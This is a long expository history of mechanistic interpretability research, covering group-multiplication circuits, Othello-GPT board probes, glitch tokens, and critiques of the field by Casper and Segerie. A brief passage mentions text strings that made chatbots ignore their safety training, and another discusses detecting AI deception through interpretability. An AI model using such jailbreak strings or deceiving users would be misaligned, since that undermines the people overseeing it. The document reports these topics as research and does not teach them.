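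In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on several groups to output the combination *xy* of two elements *x* and *y*. They explained the networks using representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, with one representation for each frequency. The proposed algorithm looks up ρ(*x*) and ρ(*y*), multiplies them to get ρ(*xy*), and scores each candidate *z* by the sum of the diagonal of ρ(*xyz*⁻¹), where *z*⁻¹ undoes *z*. This sum is largest when *z* = *xy*, because *xyz*⁻¹ then changes nothing. For rotations, the sum is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), twice the Clock's score, so the earlier algorithm is a special case.

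In Chughtai and colleagues' main network for S₅, two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part lowered the loss by 70%. Which representations a network learned, and in what order, varied between training runs. The researchers concluded that networks share a general method, but that the particular circuits are somewhat arbitrary.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task and proposed a different algorithm. A coset is one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, the 24 rearrangements in S₅ that move object 1 to position 5 form a coset.

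Suppose *y* acts first and moves object 1 to position 3, and *x* then moves whatever is in position 3 to position 5, so together they move object 1 to position 5. A neuron can check for this outcome without multiplying matrices. It receives one number that depends only on where *y* sends object 1, and another that depends only on which position *x* sends to position 5. If the two positions match, the numbers cancel and the neuron outputs nothing. If they differ, the neuron may become active and lower the scores of the coset of 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to position 5, relative to the others. Enough such neurons can rule out every wrong answer.

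Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly. In every network they examined, each neuron's weights came from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and were roughly constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had said. But Chughtai and colleagues had not shown how the neurons carry out the matrix multiplication, and Stander and colleagues had not said which values the neurons take on each coset, though poorly chosen values would make the network fail.

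What both had missed was a small set of points that the matrices shuffle among themselves. The symmetries of a tetrahedron are one example, since each of them is a matrix but also a rearrangement of the four corners. For the main representation of S₅ there are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron belongs to a pair of these points, *p* and *q*, and adds to the score of answer *z* an amount proportional to

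−(*p* · ρ(*z*)*q*) × max(0, *p* · ρ(*x*)*a* − *a* · ρ(*y*)*q*).

The second factor measures the point *y* sends *q* to and the point *x* sends to *p* along a direction *a*, and compares them. It is zero if they are the same point. Otherwise it may be positive, and the first factor then makes the penalty largest for answers that send *q* to *p*. This is the same check as the one on object 1, written with matrices. Each of the 25 pairs has its own neurons, and the separate checks add up to the right answer because they all use the same direction *a*.

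The new account also explained a puzzle from the first paper. Two representations of S₅ have the same size, but networks learn one of them far more often. Wu and colleagues pointed out that the more common one has a set of five points and needs 25 neurons, while the rarer one has a set of at least ten points and needs 100 neurons.

The reconciliation came largely from the community. Three of the four researchers were independent, the team did some of the work during MATS, and two charitable funders of AI safety research supported individual members.

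### Checking an explanation by proof

Wu and colleagues wanted better evidence than the earlier teams had offered, so they adapted a method that one of them, Jason Gross, had developed with others. They reasoned that someone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Their program starts from the network's parameters and the proposed explanation.

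1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, it calculates how far the right answer is ahead of the best wrong one in the idealised network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is greater than the possible difference.

If the right answer leads by 5 and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If it could reduce the lead by 6, it might be wrong, so the program does not count the pair. The pairs that do count give a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Because the third step measures the explanation's distance from the real parameters, a false explanation can weaken this guarantee but cannot make it false.

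The team trained 100 networks on S₅. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for all of them. The new explanation guaranteed close to 100% for about half and 0% for most of the rest, with an average of 50.4%. In many of the failures, the researchers found that the network did not match their explanation, for instance because the direction *a* was not the same for all neurons. The average was 91.7% for the 55 networks without such mismatches. This kind of check is useful because it shows where an explanation is wrong, and few of the circuit studies from this period included one.

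The proofs have limits, some of which Wu and colleagues acknowledged. A guarantee of 0% does not refute an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a program may do it too cautiously. They accepted that the coset account contained real observations that did not improve its result on their test. The proof also saved little time in practice, taking 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 seconds for trying all 14,400 pairs. It would save far more for a language model, since nobody can try every text. But a proof of accuracy also needs a definition of the right answer, and most texts have no single right continuation.

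### Why peer review missed it

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute to open their case for reforming how the field reviews research. They write that both papers passed peer review and looked credible, although their conclusions contradicted each other.

The first paper's reviewers could not have known about the conflict, since the coset paper came out months after the conference. The second paper's reviewers could see the disagreement but had no good way to settle it. Both teams had reported real properties of the same neurons, so repeating either study would have confirmed it. More experiments of the usual kind would not have helped either. Stander and colleagues had intervened on the networks to test their coset account, and the results agreed with it. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the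 account could not be true, and the results still agreed with it. The interventions could have produced evidence against the account, but agreement was only weak evidence for it. A reviewer would have had to do a separate research project to find an experiment for which the two accounts predicted different results.

Careful researchers mistook incomplete explanations of these networks for complete ones, even though the networks had one hidden layer and the task had a complete mathematical description. This is uncomfortable for the rest of the field, because researchers who study language models have less to check their explanations against.

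### What carried over

In small networks, the central finding has lasted well. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found that recurrent networks, an older design that reads its inputs one at a time, also add using a few frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the seemingly different circuits for addition share one abstract algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory of why training produces these waves from random parameters. Results on other tasks have been less tidy. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) covers further operations, including modular multiplication, and warns that they are harder to analyze exactly because some have no known formula to look for. In *Fourier Circuits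 in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), grokking became weaker as the number of inputs rose from two to five.

Chughtai and colleagues wrote that if different models learn the same circuits, lessons from small models will apply to large ones, but that otherwise researchers should look for automated methods that work directly on large models. Their own evidence suggested that models share general principles more than specific circuits, and so did the Pizza algorithm. Both results weaken the case for analysing one small network by hand and expecting to find the same details in others.

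Nanda largely agrees. In a later review of the original post, he called it one of the coolest pieces of research he had done but thought people overrated it. He valued it mainly as proof that someone could reverse-engineer an unexpected algorithm from a trained network. He thought that the techniques were "not very useful on real models", that grokking was fragile and appeared only with just the right amount of data, and that further work on algorithmic tasks was "largely played out". As evidence of influence, he listed several papers that built on the result and over 100 citations in less than a year, though he admitted that a good share of these citations only used it as proof that the field existed.

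He did hope that the algorithm would be relevant to how language models add, and some evidence supports this. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who had also worked on the Clock and the Pizza, argued that three mid-sized language models represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add them with a form of the Clock. If they are right, a finding from a one-layer network helped explain much larger models that nobody had trained specifically to add. But the task was still addition, so this is weak evidence that toy networks can explain anything else language models do.

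## Early 2023: the Othello board and the glitch tokens

Two forum posts from early 2023 made claims that outsiders could test in days. One was about a small network that plays the board game Othello, and the other was about odd strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", that ChatGPT could not repeat.

### A board that nobody showed the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any straight line of enemy discs between it and another disc of its own colour, and a move is legal only if it flips at least one disc. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from random games. It learned to predict legal moves almost without error, although its training data included neither the board nor the rules.

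Li and colleagues, who were academic researchers, used probes to find out whether the network kept track of the board anyway. A probe is a small second model trained to read a property from a network's activations, in this case whether each square is empty, black or white. A linear probe only computes weighted sums, so it works only if the property corresponds to directions in the activations. The linear probe got 20.4% of squares wrong, while a non-linear probe, which can do some computation of its own, got 1.7% wrong. The researchers then altered the activations until the non-linear probe read a different board, and the network switched to moves that were legal on that board, even when no legal game could produce it.

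So the network had a representation of the board and used it, but apparently not a linear one. This was bad news for anyone who hoped to find features as directions. Neel Nanda suspected that the non-linear probe was computing part of the board state itself. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World* (March 2023), he described neurons that responded on every other move. One seemed to detect a white disc on D1 together with a black one on E2 on odd moves, and the opposite colours on even moves. Black plays the odd moves, so each time the neuron was detecting an opponent's disc on D1 and one of the player's own on E2. The network predicts moves for both sides under the same rules, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful to it than "black" and "white".

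The choice of labels can make a linear probe fail completely. Suppose the network stores two numbers as directions. The first, *m*, is 1 if the disc on a certain square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second, *t*, is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A linear probe for "black" computes *um* + *vt* + *k*, with fixed weights *u*, *v* and *k*, and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive.

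| Player to move | Disc | *m* | *t* | Probe's result | Must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | 1 | 1 | *u* + *v* + *k* | positive |
| White | black | −1 | −1 | −*u* − *v* + *k* | positive |
| Black | white | −1 | 1 | −*u* + *v* + *k* | negative |
| White | white | 1 | −1 | *u* − *v* + *k* | negative |

The first two results add up to 2*k*, so *k* would have to be positive, but the last two also add up to 2*k*, so *k* would have to be negative. No weights can satisfy both conditions, even though the information is there. A probe for "mine" works because it can read *m* directly. Nanda guessed that the earlier non-linear probe had found both numbers and combined them.

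In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) measured the difference on 1,000 new games. The best linear probe for colours got 75% of squares right, presumably because it could still recognise empty ones. Guessing the most likely state of each square got about 62%. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe got up to 99.6%, slightly better than the non-linear probe for colours.

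### Changing one disc

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Nanda also tested whether changing that information changed the network's predicted moves. In the post, he reversed the activations' component along the mine–yours direction for one square, after the fourth or fifth layer. The predicted moves mostly changed to fit the altered board. But he had tried only a few cases, had to adjust the size of the change, and called this the weakest part of his investigation.

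The paper replaced these examples with 1,000 test cases. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, the researchers added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer:

new activations = old activations + α × direction,

where α sets the size of the change. If *N* moves are legal on the edited board, they took the network's top *N* predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. With four legal moves, for example, a top four that contains three of them has two errors. Without any change to the activations there were 2.72 errors on average. The earlier non-linear method reduced this to 0.12 and simple addition to 0.10. When the researchers erased a disc instead of flipping it, addition left 0.02 errors. This is good evidence that the directions mean what the labels say, although the addition worked well only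 when the researchers made it at enough layers.

Others have since obtained the same result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports accuracies for "mine" and "yours" within 0.1 percentage points of the paper's at every layer, and a linear probe that succeeded even on a one-layer network. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained new linear probes and made nearly perfect edits with them. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They concluded that all seven learned the board's layout and similar features of it. This supports the broader claim about boards more directly than the claim about linear directions.

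All of these models played Othello, so they show little about ordinary language models. Nanda warned that generalizing from one to the other was speculative. This network only has to predict legal moves, so it can use 128 of its 512 dimensions to represent the board. He also noted that an Othello network trained to play good moves, not just legal ones, seemed to represent the board much less well.

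Nanda made the discovery in about 20 hours over a long weekend, as a personal project. He used the trained network, data and code that Li's group had released. Andrew Lee, at the University of Michigan, ran all the experiments in the paper. Martin Wattenberg, at Harvard, had also worked on the original study.

### Many small rules

A person would work out the board by replaying the game move by move. The network has only eight layers and processes all the earlier moves in parallel, so it cannot do this for a game of 60 moves and must get the board right some other way.

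*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report by participants in Nanda's summer stream at MATS, argues that OthelloGPT combines many rules about small parts of the board. One rule is roughly that if someone plays A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to be the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result.

The participants also examined how the network gets from the board to legal moves. They listed 1,036 local patterns that can make a move legal, such as a line of the opponent's discs with the player's own disc at the far end. For 75.2% of these patterns, they found a neuron in one of three later layers that recognised the pattern, or a small group of patterns allowing the same move, almost perfectly. Disabling one of these neurons usually lowered the probability of the matching move by only about 1.5%.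 That fits a network in which many rules each contribute a little, but it is weak evidence that any particular neuron matters. In the last layer, disabling a pattern neuron raised the probability of the move by 15% on average, so these neurons seem to lower the probability of moves that earlier layers have favoured.

The participants could not rule out that the network also had a single, compact algorithm. Some readers doubted that such an algorithm was so clearly different from a collection of local checks. One pointed out that any program looks like a mass of unrelated checks when its steps run in parallel, even if a short rule generated them all. Another could not think of a more systematic method that would fit into this kind of network.

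Nanda and colleagues had earlier found a sign that the network did not rely on its internal board alone. From about the middle of the game, it often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board. Late in the game most squares are full and most empty ones are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the moves in this phase, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 for no edit, so the network was still using it. The linear directions have therefore held up in every test so far, but the network is not a tidy simulation of the game.

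### Strings that ChatGPT could not repeat

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found the glitch tokens by accident, as participants in MATS (then SERI MATS). They were developing a method for generating prompts that lead a model to a chosen output, and needed to understand the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer. They grouped similar embeddings into clusters and looked up the token nearest each cluster's centre to see what the cluster was about. The same few strings came up in many runs, and they had nothing to do with the clusters. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) lists " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint" among them.

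When they could not work out what the strings meant, they asked ChatGPT. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". An older, instruction-following version of GPT-3 gave stranger replies. When asked to repeat " guiActiveUn", it answered "You are a banana" about half the time, and it responded to other strings with insults, evasions or spelled-out nonsense.

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked this model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It failed on a few thousand, and ChatGPT could repeat all but 374 of those. They set aside 241 that were fragments of common words, such as "ysics", which ChatGPT completed to "physics". They considered the remaining 133 truly weird, and later added a few more. By mid-February, ChatGPT no longer behaved this way, apparently because OpenAI had fixed the problem.

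The post offered a "possible, partial explanation". A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, gets its vocabulary from a collection of text before the model's training begins. Any string that is common enough in that collection gets its own token. If the model's training text leaves out the pages where the string appeared, the token rarely appears in training and the model does not learn to handle it.

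The strings' origins fitted this. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* traces some to the code of online shops and others to users of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards together. In June 2023 GPT-4 still garbled " davidjl", and Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* suggests that the string came from a user with 163,477 posts on r/counting. *Glitch Token Catalog* counts how often GPT-2's tokens appear in a public imitation of its training text, and reports that most of the rarest tokens tested behaved like glitch tokens.

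### Counting them in 24 models

Sander Land and Max Bartolo, at the AI company Cohere, turned this explanation into a systematic search. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, looked for traces that a lack of training leaves in a model's parameters. Many models apply weight decay to their input embeddings, so the embedding of a token that never occurs shrinks towards zero. For models that use the same table of embeddings for input and output, this does not work, because training also changes the entries of tokens that never occur. It lowers their scores at every step, which moves them all in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo therefore took the average *u* of some tokens known to be unused, and calculated for every token's entry *E*

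distance = 1 − (*E* · *u*) / (|*E*| |*u*|),

which is 0 if the two point in exactly the same direction. They took the most suspicious 2% of tokens in each model and tried to make the model repeat them. If its probability of producing a token stayed below 1% for every prompt, they counted the token as confirmed.

Land and Bartolo could check the explanation itself on one model, OLMo, because its developers had published how often each token occurred in training. The measures followed these frequencies closely, and not just for the rarest tokens. Testing nearly the whole vocabulary instead of the top 2% raised the number of confirmed tokens only from 175 to 191, so the narrower test had missed few.

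Every one of the 24 models had some. These are eight of them:

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 999 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 993 | 10 |
| Llama2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 6 |

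GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has about three times as many confirmed glitch tokens. GPT-NeoX uses a tokenizer built from its own training text and has only 10. OLMo uses the same tokenizer as GPT-NeoX but different training text, and it has over 170. These comparisons are about as close as one can get, without training new models, to an experiment on what causes glitch tokens.

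The counts are approximate. More than four fifths of the candidates in Qwen1.5 32B passed the test, so there were probably more such tokens beyond the top 2%. Gemma 7B has the same vocabulary as Gemma 2B but only 800 confirmed tokens, so the test also depends on the model. The test confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp" in GPT-J but not in the two versions of GPT-2, though the threshold was strict enough to miss some tokens that cause trouble.

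The main finding of the first post has nevertheless held up very well. Models cannot handle certain tokens, which rarely appeared in their training data. The finding was also useful, since Google's Gemma team fixed an error in its tokenizer after Land and Bartolo reported it, and developers can now look for such tokens before releasing a model.

Other parts of the post were less rigorous. Rumbelow and Watkins found that glitch tokens in the largest GPT-2 tended to be unusually far from the average embedding, so being close to it is not a general sign of a glitch token. They guessed that rounding errors explained why the same prompt could give different replies even at settings that should exclude chance. They also sorted the replies into themes such as religion and ominous humour. Land and Bartolo tested whether a model could repeat a token, not why it said "distribute" or "banana" instead,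 so their results do not support any interpretation of these replies.

### Easy to check, hard to generalise from

Both projects needed few resources. Nanda used a weekend and a network that someone else had trained, and Rumbelow and Watkins used public models during a two-month project about something else. Both also produced claims that could easily have turned out to be false. Before Nanda's result, Chris Olah had predicted a linear representation underneath, while Wattenberg had expected a truly non-linear one. Anyone with a ChatGPT account could test the glitch tokens by typing in " SolidGoldMagikarp". One reader commented under *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* with a link to a page that contained several of the usernames, and reported that others on it caused similar behaviour.

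Having a right answer to compare with also helped. The rules of Othello determine the board after every move, and a model's output shows whether it repeated a string.

We can't infer from these two projects how often a beginner's project succeeds, because they are well known for having worked. Two successes would be a rate of 20% if there were ten similar attempts in all, but only 0.5% if there were 400. Nanda was also not a typical beginner, and even he could not count on such results. When a reader praised the speed of the Othello project, he replied that he had tried similar experiments since, "but with much less success".

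## 2023: charges of toy tasks and weak evidence, and the replies

In February 2023, a month before Nanda posted his Othello result, Stephen Casper of MIT published a series of forum posts that judged interpretability research by its value to engineers. He valued the research, which had shaped his own thinking, but large efforts were under way to bring in junior researchers, and he wanted the field to correct some habits first. He charged that researchers picked flattering examples, studied toy models and toy tasks, used methods that needed too much human effort to work on large models, and had not produced tools that could compete with other methods.

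### Casper's four charges

Casper's main examples of cherry-picking were two articles by Chris Olah and colleagues, from 2017 and 2020, about networks that classify images. The 2017 article showed pictures generated to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. In one case, the pictures seemed to show that a neuron responded to cats, foxes and car hoods. Casper looked at random pictures of this kind in a public collection and found most of them much harder to interpret than those on the article's cover. He also asked why anyone needed generated pictures, since people in a 2020 experiment had predicted a neuron's responses better from ordinary photographs. A reader replied that generated pictures can reveal which part of a photograph a neuron responds to. Casper accepted this but still wanted a test on a practical task.

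Selection is also a problem for circuits, because a network contains so many possible ones. If one in a thousand groups of neurons appears to detect curves by chance, a researcher who can choose from 100,000 groups will find about 100 convincing but meaningless examples. Casper complained that the 2020 article presented selected circuits without correcting for this.

He also objected that the papers did not explain the choice of tasks, none of which seemed especially relevant to safety. He had no evidence that researchers had tried several tasks and reported only the one that worked, but a reader could not rule it out. He thought the tasks were too easy. People use neural networks for problems that nobody can solve by writing a program, such as recognising a fox in a photograph. If a person can write down the solution, as with choosing between two names, it is much easier to guess what to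 look for inside the network.

This led Casper to object that the hard part of explaining a network is thinking of the right hypothesis, and that researchers had done this by hand, on problems where it was easy. He thought the safety community should prioritise only the mechanistic work that tried to automate this step. One reader considered that too strict, arguing that it would be enough if the human work grew much more slowly than the network, for example by a fixed amount each time the network became ten times larger.

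Casper's last charge was that the work had produced no tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. He also doubted that finding a circuit was much of an achievement. In a 2020 experiment, Ramanujan and colleagues took a network of random, untrained weights and removed the ones that hurt its performance on a task. What remained could do the task. So if researchers search a large network for a part that can do something, they may be compressing the network instead of discovering how it works. When a reader asked why such a part should not work on new inputs too, Casper said that it might, but his point was that a part may do a task in isolation without doing it inside the whole network.

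This is a good objection to faithfulness scores, which test a circuit in isolation, but it is weaker against experiments that leave the rest of the network running. For example, Hanna and colleagues gave only their greater-than circuit a false starting year, and GPT-2 small began to rate impossible dates as more likely than possible ones. The change could not have had this effect if the model did not use the circuit.

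Most of Casper's examples did not come from newcomers. Of the eight papers he mainly criticised, six were by researchers at Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The other two were Redwood's study of names and Nanda's work on modular addition. But he liked Redwood's ablation tests, and thought Nanda and colleagues had left "little room for plausible doubt" about how their network worked. The charges were therefore about a kind of research that laboratories had begun and newcomers were taking up.

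He also defended exploratory work, including work on toy models. But he thought it took up too much of the field's effort, and that anyone doing it should be able to explain how it might lead to something practical.

### Old ideas under new names

Elsewhere in the series, Casper accused the safety community of isolating itself from academic research and reinventing or renaming its ideas. His clearest example was superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons. Academic researchers had long worked on disentanglement, the closely related problem of making networks represent different properties separately. He also warned people who were trying to extract a model's hidden knowledge not to reinvent the literature on probes. And he thought that explaining a network mechanistically was a form of program synthesis, an established field in which computers write programs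 from a description or examples.

One reader found the word "reinventing" far too strong. The reader thought it possible, but not obvious, that interpretability needed program synthesis, and argued that a deep understanding of small mechanisms might pay off in ways that are hard to predict. Casper agreed that it might, but called the argument a little hand-wavy.

The accusation had some basis, since academics had used activation patching earlier. But a renamed idea can still be correct, and the harm from reinvention is mostly wasted effort and missed warnings. The isolation also seems to have decreased. Casper co-wrote the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues, as did Nanda, Rumbelow, researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and academics such as David Bau and Martin Wattenberg.

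### Two networks chosen by the critic

Casper also gave the field a chance to prove him wrong. He trained two small networks on labels that followed secret rules, and challenged researchers to recover the rules by examining the networks. He and Nanda promised $1,500 to charity for the solutions. As far as Casper knew, a solution would be the first mechanistic explanation of a task that the researchers had not picked themselves.

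Stefan Heimersheim, who had co-written the docstring study, and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first challenge at a hackathon. They published the solution in May 2023 as *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. The network sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two classes, and Casper had supplied a picture of a 1 as a hint. They found that 48 of the 200 neurons in a late layer detected similarity to this 1, 31 detected similarity to its negative, and the other 121 did nothing. The network put a picture in class 1 if either group responded strongly enough, and in class 0 otherwise.

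Their rule subtracts one half from every pixel in the picture of the 1, multiplies the result pixel by pixel with the new picture, and adds up the products. It assigns the new picture to class 0 if the total lies in a certain middle range. This rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of pictures. Casper's actual rule used the total difference in brightness between the two pictures, which is almost equivalent when most pixels are black or white.

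Experiments on the network also supported the explanation. When Heimersheim and Hobbhahn disabled the 31 neurons for the negative, the network did no better than chance on pictures that resembled the negative, but its performance on the others hardly changed. Disabling the 48 neurons for the 1 had the opposite effect. When they applied causal scrubbing, 93% to 94% of the labels stayed the same. Their first attempt to disable neurons had failed because they set activations to zero, which was not the resting level of the neurons for the negative, and almost every picture moved to class 1. They had to use each neuron's minimum instead.

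Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, called this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability and for causal scrubbing. He was sure that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the hint, but he regretted it because another person had used it to find the rule just by trying out the model, without looking inside.

The second network was a one-layer transformer that received two numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. Casper's rule was a short program with several curved boundaries and a remainder after division by 8. The network gave the right answer for 98.6% of pairs. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn reported in the second part of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* that it did so without learning the program. When they fixed the attention heads at their average behaviour, the network still gave the same answer for 92.9% of pairs.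 Its decision depended mainly on two directions in the activations, and it answered 1 if the values along both were high enough. When they scrubbed everything that should not matter on this account, the network was still right for 94.1% of pairs.

They concluded that the network had memorised its training examples in a compressed form and filled in the gaps between them. The original rule could not be read from the network because it was not there. They did not see this as a failure, because they had wanted to know what the network did. Casper partly agreed and declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk", but he thought the result should lower people's hopes. If networks often fill in gaps between examples, researchers should not expect to find many neat algorithms like the one for modular addition. And someone who studied a network to learn new facts about the world might understand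 the network perfectly and still not learn the facts.

A later post, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, its author's first technical post on the forum, disagreed and argues that the network does have a coherent algorithm. When all the answers are drawn as a grid, with a row for each first number, every row follows one of six patterns, such as all 1s, or 0s followed by 1s. In this account, some neurons raise the score for 1 or 0 along a whole row, others do so only from the left or the right, and together they roughly determine where the answer changes. Four hand-picked neurons out of 1,024 were enough to match the network on 98.7% of pairs. The attention heads also did more than Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected. The network's answers matched the original 92.9% of the time with all eight heads fixed at their average, and 98.9% of the time with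 two of them left free.

The author had not tested the new account independently and did not claim to be certain. Casper found the evidence for it compelling and thought the difference between the two solutions would make a good case study. High scores did not settle the matter, as they had not in the dispute over group multiplication.

So the challenge partly answered one of Casper's charges. The solvers had not chosen the networks, and within about three months they had explained a good deal about both. But each solution took two fairly experienced researchers about 24 working hours, plus a couple of days for further tests and writing, and several other people who tried got stuck. Casper himself called the challenges "completely toy", and solving them did not show whether the approach would work on a large model or be useful there.

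One reader of his verdict replied that toy problems need few resources, are open to more people, and let researchers work on one difficulty at a time. Small models can still be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has fully explained. ARC argues that an explanation should let someone estimate a model's loss from its mechanism, and compares such estimates with those obtained by running the model on samples. By that standard, researchers could fail to explain a model a hundred thousand times smaller than GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters.

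### Segerie's case against the field's popularity

In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught at AI safety bootcamps in France, asked whether even good interpretability results would reduce the danger from advanced AI. This was a broader attack than Casper's, since Casper had mostly criticised how people did the research. Segerie started from Nanda's list of 20 ways in which interpretability might help, and disagreed with most of them. He admitted that he had deliberately overstated his claims to start a discussion.

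Segerie argued that for almost any practical purpose, some method that does not look inside the model works better. For example, researchers had recently found, without using interpretability, strings of text that made leading chatbots ignore their safety training. He suspected that the safety community would have been very excited if interpretability researchers had found such strings by studying a model's internals. He also doubted that interpretability could predict what future models would do. Researchers had noticed grokking by watching a network's performance, and only then looked for the mechanism.

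Many people hoped to use interpretability to catch a model deceiving its users. Segerie did not see how explaining a circuit for names would help. Even a complete list of a model's features might not be enough. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a model inclined to use them or to one that can recognise them in photographs. Dangerous abilities such as hacking also depend on many features that are harmless by themselves. He expected that if a company ever discovered deception in a model, it would do so by talking to the model.

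He also thought the research might do harm. It could make people feel they understood a model when they did not, and its discoveries about how networks work might help companies build more powerful ones.

Only after this did he turn to junior researchers, too many of whom, he argued, were choosing interpretability over other work. He gave several figures:

- At the end of the June 2023 course of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety engineering, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability.
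- Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons.
- At the last three bootcamps where he had taught, all the students were interested in interpretability at the start.

Interpretability was also among the most competitive subjects at MATS, and Segerie worried that people who tried hard to get in and failed would lose motivation. He admitted that he had sent too many people into the field himself. He was less sure that the field had too many senior researchers.

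A person who had run that ARENA course objected that its final projects were meant as practice in engineering and teamwork, not as important research, and that students chose interpretability partly because they had spent so much time around people who did it. That is a good reason not to treat the 14 projects as career choices. But the students' reason for choosing interpretability also supports Segerie's explanation that people drifted into the field without asking what it was for. None of his figures measures the share of all junior researchers who worked on interpretability, though they do fit with its large share at MATS the following winter.

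Segerie did credit the field with one real benefit, attracting attention. The glitch tokens could show the public how unpredictable models are, and the Othello result could persuade sceptics that a language model does more than repeat phrases. But he would have preferred most of the people the field attracted to work on something else, such as governance.

### What the defenders answered, and what they conceded

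Richard Ngo, who had written career advice for people entering AI safety, thought Segerie was asking the wrong question. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo saw interpretability as the best chance of a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this was reason enough to pursue it. He was not surprised that Segerie could not see how it would help with deception, because nobody could see that until someone had invented the technique.

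Segerie replied that Ngo's argument would justify almost any research, since almost any might lead to an unforeseeable breakthrough, and that choosing between projects still requires specific reasons for each. Another commenter thought a principled understanding was more likely to come from mathematical theories of deep learning, with interpretability supplying the facts that a theory must explain. Ngo's argument is a good defence of having some people in the field, but it gives no way to decide how many. Ngo partly agreed with Segerie on that question, writing that if the figures were right, people were probably "overweighting" interpretability.

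Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, speaking only for himself, gave more specific reasons. He hoped interpretability would make new things possible that others could build safety techniques on. For example, if two AI systems debated a question in front of a human judge and each could check the other's internal reasoning, each could criticise that reasoning as well as the stated arguments. Or if researchers could identify the fact a model's decision depends on, they could construct situations to test whether the model handles that fact correctly. Shah did not claim that anyone had such tools, and he thought it would be very hard to predict which ones would exist after some more years of work.

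He then conceded that he had become less excited about analysing circuits for simple algorithmic tasks by hand, because these projects all used the same established techniques and did less than they could to extend them. He preferred projects with a practical goal, such as fixing a fault in a model, because researchers who had misunderstood the model would fail and discover their mistake. He did not yet expect interpretability to beat existing methods at such tasks.

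Shah also pointed out that most of Segerie's objections applied to nearly all technical AI safety work. Segerie agreed. He thought most such work was less important than governance, and had picked interpretability as a narrower target. A reader who does not share his view of governance therefore has less reason to accept his conclusion about interpretability.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was harsher about the results so far. He thought mechanistic interpretability would be useful only if it succeeded very ambitiously. He defined such success as being able to pick a part of a model at random and almost always explain 90% of what training had put into it. A model rebuilt entirely from such explanations should perform like one trained with 90% of the original computing power. He estimated that the explanations for a trillion-parameter model might run to 100 million words, or 200,000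 pages.

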